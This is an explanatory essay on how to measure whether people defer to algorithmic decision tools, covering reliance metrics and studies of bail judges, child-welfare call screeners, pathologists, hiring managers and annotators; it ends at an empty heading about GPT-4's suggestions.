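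The study also needs **a stable mix of cases**. Under one of the about 110 sections of Kentucky's law, police were to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, so some of the easiest bail decisions disappeared on the day the recommendations arrived. If judges had mostly agreed about those cases, measured disagreement would have risen even if no judge had decided cases differently. Albright therefore excluded such offences for the whole period. In Virginia, prosecutors could have changed their charges to make defendants eligible or ineligible for scoring, so Stevenson and Doleac checked that the number of eligible cases hadn't jumped.

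The next measure is **variation between judges**, which the Kentucky and Virginia studies didn't track over time. Within each court that assigns cases at random, researchers would estimate every judge's severity before and after the tool was adopted, subtract the variation due to chance, and compare the change with that in courts still waiting for the tool. They should also check whether judges kept their places in the ranking, to detect the kind of swap shown in the table above. Such a study can work even if many judges have small caseloads. In Kentucky, only 114 of 433 judges had made at least 50 decisions on low- and moderate-risk defendants both before and after the law, but they accounted for 97.5% of the decisions. To detect pattern noise, several judges should also decide the same set of files.

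Finally, to tell **whether decisions moved towards the tool**, researchers need to know what it would have recommended in cases where nobody saw its output. Virginia had no scores for people sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac had to approximate them from incomplete records. A court could avoid this problem by running the tool silently for a few months before showing anyone its output. If the spread between judges then falls but their decisions come no closer to the tool's recommendations, something else has probably made them more alike. If their decisions move towards the tool but the spread stays the same, some judges have probably followed it much more than others. If both happen, the tool is the likely cause, though judges could be following it because it's right, because following it is safe or because they have stopped examining the cases themselves.

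Evaluations have to continue for years. Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits and Virginia's seem to have lost interest, so an evaluation that stopped after six months would have measured their reaction to a new tool.

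## Do deciders still catch the tool's errors?

The most direct test for abdication is to compare how often deciders follow the tool when it is right and when it is wrong, because copying the tool and agreeing with it look the same when it is right. Deciders who still weigh the evidence will follow the tool less often when it is wrong, provided that something in the file shows the error, while those who follow it whatever the evidence will do so equally often either way.

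### What happens after a disagreement

The test works best if deciders record their own answer before they see the tool's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that sorts disagreements between the two answers into four outcomes.

| First judgement | Tool | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the tool's answer | Correct AI reliance |
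| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the tool's answer | Over-reliance |

Researchers build two standard measures on these counts:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the tool's corrections that the decider accepts: correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance).
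- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that the decider keeps when the tool is wrong: correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance).

The ideal is 1 on both. Complete abdication gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

The imaginary benefits tool is right 90% of the time, caseworkers alone are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of the tool's. Out of 1,000 applications, a caseworker's first answer matches the tool's on 740. On the other 260, the tool is right 180 times and the caseworker 80 times. The table shows four ways of handling those 260.

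| After a disagreement, the caseworker | Tool's corrections accepted | Own right answers kept | RAIR | RSR | Agrees with the tool | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 180 of 180 | 0 of 80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 90% |
| Never switches | 0 of 180 | 80 of 80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 74% | 80% |
| Switches at random, 60% of the time | 108 of 180 | 32 of 80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 89.6% | 86% |
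| Checks the file again | 144 of 180 | 68 of 80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 89.6% | 93.2% |

The first three caseworkers are as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, so each one's RAIR and RSR add up to 1. The caseworker who checks the file again has a total of 1.65. A total well above 1 is evidence that people can tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones.

Without the recorded first answers, an evaluator could still compare how often each caseworker's final decision matches the tool's right answers and its wrong ones. The evaluator could then identify the caseworker who always switches, because that caseworker matches 100% of both. But the random switcher would match 92% of the right answers and only 68% of the wrong ones. That gap could be mistaken for vigilance, but it comes entirely from the caseworker's first reading of the file. After that reading, the random switcher gives up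 right answers as readily as wrong ones.

### Why overall agreement doesn't measure automation bias

On 740 applications, the caseworker's first answer already matched the tool's, so these cases provide no evidence of whether she would have deferred to it. Von Felten and colleagues leave such cases out for this reason. An overall agreement rate includes them, which is why the caseworker who never switches still agrees with the tool 74% of the time. The last two caseworkers in the table have identical agreement rates, but one keeps more than twice as many of her right answers as the other.

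Some researchers nevertheless measure automation bias by how often people agree with the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole, with AI recommendations that were right exactly half the time. Participants agreed with 58.85% of the recommendations, and with 56.61% when they also saw a chart describing the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers couldn't conclude that the chart reduced automation bias.

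Because the advice was right half the time, we can work out how often participants followed right and wrong recommendations from their agreement and accuracy rates. With the plain recommendations, participants were right 59.38% of the time, so they followed about 68% of the right recommendations and 49% of the wrong ones. They had been right about 60% of the time on their own, so uninfluenced they would have agreed with about 60% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. The advice therefore raised agreement by about 8 points when it was right and about 10 points when it was wrong. Participants were still judging for themselves to some extent, but there is no sign that they resisted wrong advice more than right advice.

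Measuring only how often people accept the AI's corrections can also make persuasion look like better judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised this rate (RAIR) compared with explanations that only listed features. But they also lowered the rate at which people kept their own right answers when the AI was wrong (RSR), by 1% to 25% compared with no explanation.

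*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem. With explanations, people correctly followed or rejected advice in 2 to 4 percentage points more cases. Yet they overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their overall score, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

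### The software fault in Allegheny County

Most experiments on reliance test novices, including 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) instead studied trained staff who saw wrong scores in their real work because of a software fault.

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or maltreatment to "screen in", meaning send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores risk from 1 to 20 using government records about the people involved, such as past welfare cases and criminal history. The score combines predictions of whether the county will remove a child from the home and whether someone will call about the child again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the worker sees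 a "mandatory screen-in" flag but can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

The fault was in the live database queries, some of which wrongly returned zeros. The researchers later compared the score that each worker had seen with the one the model should have produced. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a longer version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cover 10,946 calls after the tool arrived. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them and too high in 24%, though often not by much. (The two versions use somewhat different sets of cases, so their percentages don't always match.)

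The tool clearly influenced the workers' decisions. Across the 20 scores, the correlation between the correct score and the screen-in rate rose from 0.90 before the tool to 0.98 afterwards. Workers screened in 77% of the calls that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of all other calls, down from 61%. Screening patterns had been similar in 2015 and the first half of 2016, so the change probably wasn't part of an existing trend.

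But the workers didn't follow the tool blindly either. If they had, two families with a displayed score of 13 would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever their correct scores. In the 2020 analysis, among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15% of the second, so the workers were picking out families who seemed to need help.

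The fault also removed the flag from 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had one. Workers screened in these calls about as often as the ones whose flag appeared. Most of these calls still displayed fairly high scores, which must have helped. But in the 2020 analysis, the screen-in rate stayed about the same even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, so there is little sign here of omission errors.

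The evidence on wrongly displayed flags is weaker. Workers overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the wrong ones, which is the hoped-for pattern, but the longer version contains only 41 wrong flags, so chance could easily explain the 9-point gap. Fogliato and colleagues also found hints that a wrong flag made workers more likely to screen in a call than no flag would have, and that these investigations led to services less often. Both findings can be true, because workers may have doubted the wrong flags more than the right ones and still followed some of them, especially as an override needed a supervisor's approval.

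This doesn't show that workers noticed the fault. They may have listened to the call, read the records and reached a view that differed from the displayed score. The fault also didn't affect families at random. A query can wrongly return zero only for a family that has something on record, and even a correct score is only a prediction, so the families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than their correct scores implied. It is therefore hard to say how well workers detected errors in the score. But they still used evidence beyond the score, which is enough to rule out wholesale abdication.

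De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did well. They could still see the correct records, even when the tool was using wrong ones. Many had learned the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. The tool also gave no explanation for its score. An explanation might have exposed the zeros or led workers to think they needn't look at the records themselves. Nobody knows whether workers hired after 2016, who have never done the job without a score, would catch as many errors.

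The tool made workers' decisions on the riskiest calls more alike. Before they had it, two randomly chosen calls that deserved a flag would have received the same decision about 55% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was about 65%. For other calls, it hardly changed, going from 52% to 50%. Workers also continued to respond to evidence that the displayed score didn't reflect. Together, these results are what we would expect if the tool made decisions more consistent without causing abdication.

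It's less clear that the workers' decisions became more alike. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared 11 call screeners who had handled many calls both before and after the tool arrived, and found no significant change in consistency between them. With so few screeners, they could easily have missed a modest change. They also found that after the tool arrived, a larger share of the children whom workers screened in needed further action or were the subject of another call within 60 days, though part of this gain faded. The county changed its rules on home visits for young children at around the same time, so the tool may not be the only cause of these results.

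### Pathologists who gave up right answers

In medical experiments, experts catch some of the tool's errors and adopt others. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts, at least half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system that was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

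The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched from their earlier side of that line to the AI's. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so the AI did slightly more harm than good at that threshold.

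Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of 7%. They note that earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures can make the problem look small, because the experts could only make this mistake when their own first estimate was right and the AI was wrong, which was not the case for most of the 560 estimates. If it was the case for 100 of them, for example, the experts would have given up 38% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and their RSR would be 0.62.

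There were 19 harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates in general when they were short of time. An organisation that counted only how often its staff adopted wrong answers would have missed the harm from time pressure.

The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and about 0.30 when it was further away. Abdication would have produced a weight near 1 in both cases. Some of the difference may be due to occasion noise. The AI is more likely to have the better estimate on images where the expert's first attempt happened to be poor, and a second attempt would probably have been closer to the truth even without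 advice. A second unaided reading would show how much of the difference was due to this noise and how many of the 67 changes would have happened without advice.

Giving the worse estimate a weight of 0.30 isn't necessarily a mistake either, since even a less accurate estimate deserves some weight. Harm is easier to see in yes-or-no decisions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies in areas such as heart tracings and drug administration, which found that wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely. If clinicians would otherwise get 20% of cases wrong, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

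### Testing with seeded errors

Researchers rarely get to study faults like Allegheny's. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such faults are fairly common but organisations seldom admit to them. Fogliato and colleagues describe one other example, in which Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied the effects of mistakes people had made when calculating recommended sentences in Maryland. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. An evaluator who pooled the two kinds of mistake could have missed that the low recommendations swayed judges.

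An organisation can seed errors instead of waiting for a fault. It takes finished cases whose right answers it knows, replaces the tool's output with a wrong answer in a random selection, and mixes these cases into ordinary work. Someone has to intercept the decisions before they affect anyone. Seeding errors into live reports of child abuse would be indefensible, so Fogliato and colleagues had to rely on an accident.

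Random selection avoids the main weakness of the Allegheny study, because the cases with wrong outputs will be no riskier or harder than the rest. The organisation can also give the same cases to three groups of deciders: one sees the right output, one the wrong output and one no output. Suppose deciders without the tool get 80% right and deciders with the wrong output get 55% right. The wrong output has then turned about 25 of every 80 right answers into wrong ones, which implies an RSR of about 0.69. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did much worse when a fake AI was wrong, but that gap alone can't show how many of the wrong readings they would have made without advice.

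Using three groups also means that nobody has to record a first judgement. Asking for one can hide the problem the test is meant to find, because it makes people open the file, and a caseworker who has abdicated no longer does that. The first judgement may not be independent of the tool either. Von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated use of an AI could influence the answers people gave before they saw its advice.

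Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Tools often fail on difficult or unusual cases, where people struggle too, whereas swapping in wrong answers at random will put many of them on easy files. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors on easy files and 30% on hard ones. If half of the seeded errors are on easy files, reviewers will catch 60% of the seeded errors. If only a tenth of the tool's real errors are on easy files, they will catch 36% of the real ones. One remedy is to seed mistakes that the tool actually made, once later events or a specialist review have established the right answer.

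The test should also include a mistake that the tool makes repeatedly, because scattered random errors would not show whether people can cope with one. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people used a tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. They were worse at judging when to rely on it if its training data contained too many dengue cases. The errors in the test should be ones that a careful reader of the file could catch, because missing any other kind isn't abdication.

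People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Staff who expect seeded errors may check more carefully than usual, particularly if the errors are much more frequent than in normal work. But volunteers in an online study may take less care than they would with a real patient, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge of their own experiment. The catch rate measured in a special test session could therefore be too high or too low. Spreading a few seeded cases over several months of ordinary work makes them harder to recognise, but it also takes longer to collect enough of them to measure a catch rate.

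## Do departures from the tool add information or noise?

Seeded errors work only if someone already knows the right answer. When a bail judge decides whether to jail a defendant until trial, nobody knows whether that person would skip court or commit a crime. An evaluator can instead ask whether the judge's overrides led to better outcomes than the tool would have produced alone. A poor result would show that the overrides did harm, but it wouldn't prove abdication.

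Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three things that can affect a judge's prediction. The first is recorded facts available to both the judge and the tool, such as age, charges and criminal history. The second is private information, meaning relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The third is irrelevant cues, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. An override based on the tattoo may improve the decision, while one based on tiredness adds noise. The judge can't always tell private information from irrelevant cues, because a defendant who stares at the floor may be sorry or may have slept badly in a cell. A judge may also override the tool because she weighs the recorded facts differently, which could help or harm, since many of these tools are simple points systems.

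### Misconduct that nobody can observe

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied overrides by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using data on 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detaining those who scored 6, about 16% of the total. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The study defined misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

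Some of these overrides had nothing to do with predicting misconduct. A judge who wants fewer people in jail will release some defendants against the tool's advice even if she agrees with it about who is riskiest. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%, so comparing every judge with the tool's own recommendations would have confused leniency with poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. This removes level noise, so the comparison depends only on which defendants the judge released.

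For example, suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 700 of them are among the 800 with the lowest scores. The judge has released 100 people whom the tool would have detained, and detained 100 whom it would have released. Court records show how many of the 100 released people misbehaved, say 30. But the 100 detained people were in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have misbehaved. If 11 would have, the judge's choices led to 19 extra cases of misconduct among 800 releases, or 2.4 percentage points. If 40 would have, the judge did better than the tool.

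If judges use private information well, the defendants they jail are more dangerous than their scores imply. Assuming that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores would hide the judges' skill.

Random assignment offers a way around the problem. The court's judges worked rotating shifts, so judges who covered the same time slots received similar defendants. If one judge released every defendant who scored below some cutoff, that judge's records would show the misconduct rate for the whole group, including people other judges would have jailed. Without such a judge, researchers can estimate that rate by comparing judges who release different shares of the group. If judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct among those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%, extending the line to 100% gives 14%. Angelova and colleagues repeated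 this for a series of cutoffs to estimate the misconduct rate under the tool at each release rate from about 70% upwards.

The method assumes that the line continues as expected beyond the most lenient judges. It usually doesn't have to extend far, because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumed that all the jailed defendants would have misbehaved or that none would.

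### Most overrides made things worse

The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% and 10% in the article published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

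The comparison with a lottery sounds worse than it is, because the tool was only slightly better than a lottery. Under the judges, 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved. A lottery would have produced about 14.7% at any release rate, and the tool about 13.5% at the judges' release rates. Fairly modest mistakes could therefore erase the tool's whole advantage. The figure of nearly 70% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 42% to 97%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the tool is much stronger. At least 87% still did worse when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else.

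Releasing everyone would apparently have reduced the misconduct rate per person released from 15.9% to 14.7%. The total amount of misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to about 15, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The judges also differed widely from one another. Among judges with the same release rate, one near the top of the range had a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher than one near the bottom. Luck explains only part of that gap. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for chance. Judges whose early record predicted a misconduct rate 1 point above the tool's were, on average, about 0.7 points above it later.

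### What the better judges did differently

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues put every judge with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool in a weaker group and everyone else in a stronger group. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded facts. An auditor could not have told the groups apart by counting overrides or by checking which scores they fell on.

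The researchers then trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. Its predictions show what the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits consistently and responded to nothing else. For both groups, these predicted decisions were slightly worse than the tool's. The stronger judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, which suggests that they were using private information well. The weaker judges' real decisions were worse than predicted, so whatever else they responded to seems to have been noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar result from an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which a model trained to imitate bail judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did.

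This comparison is biased in favor of the stronger group because the researchers sorted judges by the misconduct of the people they released. A judge who was merely lucky would tend to land in the stronger group and also to beat the model. There is more convincing evidence that doesn't depend on misconduct.

Part of it comes from the report that judges read before each hearing, which included facts that the tool didn't use. Judges usually made up their minds from this report, before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or about whom a court officer had noted a particular concern, although both did predict misconduct.

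Angelova and colleagues also studied judges who had just heard a case in which police had arrested someone on pretrial release for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, these judges' release rate for other defendants was 5.4 percentage points lower than usual, and then it returned to normal. This drop was occasion noise, because such crimes are rare and a different judge had usually released the person arrested, so the case gave little information about the next defendant. The additional people jailed were mostly low-risk defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones.

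The drop was 5.6 points in the weaker group and zero in the stronger group. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between the groups is just short of conventional statistical significance, so it is suggestive evidence that the better judges ignored the shocking case.

The stronger judges also set money bail less often and were more likely to require supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and less on demographic facts such as race. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of the stronger judges may have added something the tool couldn't by choosing better release conditions rather than by better predicting who was dangerous.

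### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

A judge might knowingly release a slightly riskier defendant because that person has a child to look after. The test would count this deliberate choice as a bad prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, and it makes overrides at sentencing especially hard to assess, since judges there may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk.

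Angelova and colleagues first reply that bail is different. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court explicitly told them so. A judge who released someone for another reason would have failed at the task the law set, even if the reason was good.

The researchers also looked for signs that judges had other aims. Judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but the results were similar for each kind of misconduct. When the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Judges might have accepted more misconduct in return for smaller racial disparities, but the more accurate judges also tended to do better on racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the tool, measured among defendants equally likely to misbehave. If judges were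 favouring certain groups of people, their predictions should look better when compared with the tool's within each group, but at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group by race, age, education and seriousness of charge.

These checks rule out the most obvious alternatives, but they can't detect an aim that applies across all the groups, such as keeping parents with their children. So the study shows that most judges did badly at the task the law set them, and that poor prediction is the most likely reason, though it doesn't prove this.

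Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used the same method in a setting where other aims clearly mattered. Sweden's public employment service uses a tool that predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommends job-search help or training for those with poor prospects. The others look for work on their own. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so their assignment to caseworkers is close to random.

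If caseworkers give programme places to those who need them most, the people left to search alone should be the ones who would find work anyway. Caseworkers' departures from the tool lowered the employment rate in this group by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the tool. But caseworkers must record a reason when they depart from a recommended programme, and when the reason was a jobseeker's good prospects, those jobseekers found work more often than a random selection would have. The caseworkers could therefore predict to some extent who would find work, and Rambjer concludes that other aims explain part of the shortfall.

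Caseworkers could reasonably depart from the tool to give places to the people who would benefit most, who aren't always those with the worst prospects. If they were doing this successfully, their departures should have raised overall employment. Instead, Rambjer found that the departures reduced it. The caseworkers don't seem to have achieved this aim, though they may have had others.

### Hiring managers' exceptions

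Employers also have missing outcomes, because a firm never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but let managers hire whom they liked. Hiring an applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired counted as an exception.

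The median stay in these jobs was only 99 days, so the firms cared about how long people lasted. Workers stayed about 25% longer once managers had the test, but managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, stays were 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week for a typical worker.

The firms didn't assign applicants to managers at random, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who chose from similar pools of applicants. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so if a green applicant turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire looked like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. But the pattern remained when they kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a manager was less likely to run out of green applicants.

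Some applicants whom a manager first passed over were hired in a later month, which reveals some of the missing outcomes. Green applicants hired later stayed 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, a difference small enough to be chance. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer. Managers might still have been right to make exceptions if they were picking people who worked faster but left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers and found no sign of such a trade-off.

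The hiring study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer. Unlike the bail study, it can't show how many managers would have done better by always following the test, or whether a few made consistently good exceptions.

### When human departures help

Overrides are most likely to help when the tool is weak or lacks facts that people can see. Both conditions held in Allegheny County when the software showed call workers wrong scores but they could still see the correct records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues found a weak tool in Dane County, where following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations would have produced more errors than judges deciding without it, partly because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily.

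Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested human changes to algorithmic prices in two field experiments at a large European online retailer, covering about 700,000 products. Some changes hurt the company's results and others improved them. The researchers could predict which changes were likely to help, so the company could in principle keep those and block the rest.

People can have useful knowledge even when they aren't overriding a tool. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm drew up each analyst's list of cases. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The managers probably knew something about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm didn't account for.

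Rambjer also cites *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) as a case from child protection in which people and an algorithm working together improved outcomes. That improvement alone doesn't show whether people's departures from the algorithm helped.

### Fewer overrides, less variation

When deciders stop overriding a tool, their decisions become more alike, whether their overrides were good or bad. Suppose a court has ten judges with equal caseloads and the same release rate. Each independently overrides the tool in 18% of cases. Nine have misconduct rates 3 percentage points above the tool's, and the tenth's is 2 points below the tool's.

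| Who stops overriding | How often two judges would disagree on a case | Court's misconduct rate compared with the tool's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 2.5 points higher |
| Only the best judge | 27% | 2.7 points higher |
| Only the nine weaker judges | 4% | 0.2 points lower |
| All ten | 0% | The same |

If the nine weaker judges stop departing from the tool, the court removes noise and becomes more consistent and more accurate. If only the best judge stops, disagreement still falls, but the court becomes less accurate because it loses that judge's private information. If all ten stop, the judges agree perfectly, but the court loses the best judge's improvements on the tool.

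The court could reach the third row only if it knew whose overrides were worth keeping. Counting overrides might help an employer like those in the hiring study, where managers who made more exceptions did worse, but it wouldn't have helped the bail court, where the stronger and weaker judges overrode equally often. Even the judges' track records were of limited use. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per judge, but found most of their estimates of individual judges' performance too imprecise to be reliable.

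## How can deference be detected when no right answer is agreed?

A bail court learns which of the people it released missed a hearing, but many decisions have no later event that shows who was right. There is no way to find out for certain whether an online comment was hateful, and radiologists may never agree on whether a faint bone spur is early arthritis. Evaluators in these fields usually adopt a set of expert labels as the reference standard, and their conclusions can depend heavily on which set they adopt.

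### The same decisions, two answer keys

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Every student read the full set twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with an AI tool. The images came from a public repository, where half of them were labelled healthy and half arthritic. The tool was deliberately mediocre and matched those labels on 35 of the 50.

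The students matched the repository's labels 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the tool, a gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the labels or the tool's output. Their scale runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe), where 1 means doubtful and 2 or more counts as arthritis. The panel gave 23 of the 50 images a 1. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% alone and 80.8% with the tool, and the main analysis couldn't distinguish that gain from chance. There was also no significant gain when the doubtful images were all counted as healthy or all counted as arthritic.

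Most of the original gain had come from the doubtful images. On those 23, students who saw the tool's answer changed 116 answers to match the repository's label and 26 to contradict it. The tool was trained on other images from the repository and matched the repository's label on 15 of the 23, so students who switched to the tool's answer were usually switching to that label too. That is an improvement only if the repository labels borderline cases correctly, and the panel couldn't say whether it does.

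Measures of reliance also change, because they depend on which advice counts as wrong. The panel judged five knees arthritic that were labelled healthy in the repository. The tool had classified three of them as arthritic, so using the panel's labels changed 101 decisions to agree with it from over-reliance to sound judgement. The tool had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 decisions changed from sound judgement to over-reliance.

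How the doubtful images are classified made an even bigger difference. If they all count as healthy, the students accepted wrong advice 354 times, including 247 false alarms. If they all count as arthritic, the students accepted wrong advice 533 times, and every one was a missed case of disease. Evaluators could therefore use the same decisions to argue either that the tool makes people overcautious or that it makes them complacent.

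The panel's labels aren't necessarily better than the repository's. Its three members disagreed widely before they discussed the images (kappa was 0.181 on the five-grade scale), and their grades were higher on average than the repository's. The set of 27 clear images is also small, and it is unbalanced enough that calling every knee arthritic would have been right 77.8% of the time. Two secondary analyses found a small gain on those images, so the tool may have helped a little. Teenagers with no medical training may also treat advice differently from how radiologists do.

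With text, even a better panel may not help, because careful readers can disagree about what a passage means. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students (the researchers themselves) independently applied the same written instructions. Apart from one older model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models and the crowd workers also disagreed among themselves about the texts that the students disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a person and a model differ, the person's label shouldn't automatically take precedence.

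They also found that clarifying a vague set of instructions brought people's answers closer to one another and to the models' answers. Nobody had seen anyone else's answers, so nobody could have been deferring. An organisation that wants more consistent labels could try clarifying its instructions before it buys a tool.

Without an agreed right answer, an evaluator can't count the tool's errors. The evaluator can still find out how much people's answers depend on the tool by changing its suggestion, asking people for an answer before they see the suggestion, or taking the tool away.

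### Changing the suggestion

An evaluator can test for deference by randomly assigning each annotator one of two competent tools, then looking at the cases where the tools differ. If annotators agree more because they follow their tool, each group's answers will cluster around those of its own tool. If they agree more because the tool helped them see what is in the text, it shouldn't matter much which tool they had.

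Suppose tool A labels 200 borderline comments as hateful and tool B labels the same comments as acceptable. Without either tool, annotators split evenly on each comment.

| How annotators respond | Say "hateful" with tool A | Say "hateful" with tool B | Two people with the same tool agree | Two people with different tools agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore both tools | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
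| Follow whichever tool they have | 80% | 20% | 68% | 32% |
| Converge on the evidence | 80% | 80% | 68% | 68% |

An organisation with only one tool would see agreement rise from 50% to 68% in both of the last two rows. It could tell the two cases apart only by comparing people who had different tools.

A large difference between the groups is evidence of deference, but not necessarily of abdication. An annotator who accepts the tool's suggestion when a comment can reasonably be read either way might still reject a suggestion that the text plainly contradicts.

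A suggestion can also carry real information. Tool A might alert people to a slur they didn't recognise, and they would then be right to choose a different label from people using tool B. One way to check is to show a third group both suggestions. If tool A's users had noticed something real, most of the third group should choose A's label. If they were only following the tool, the third group should split roughly evenly, as unaided annotators do.

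### What happened to GPT-4's suggestions

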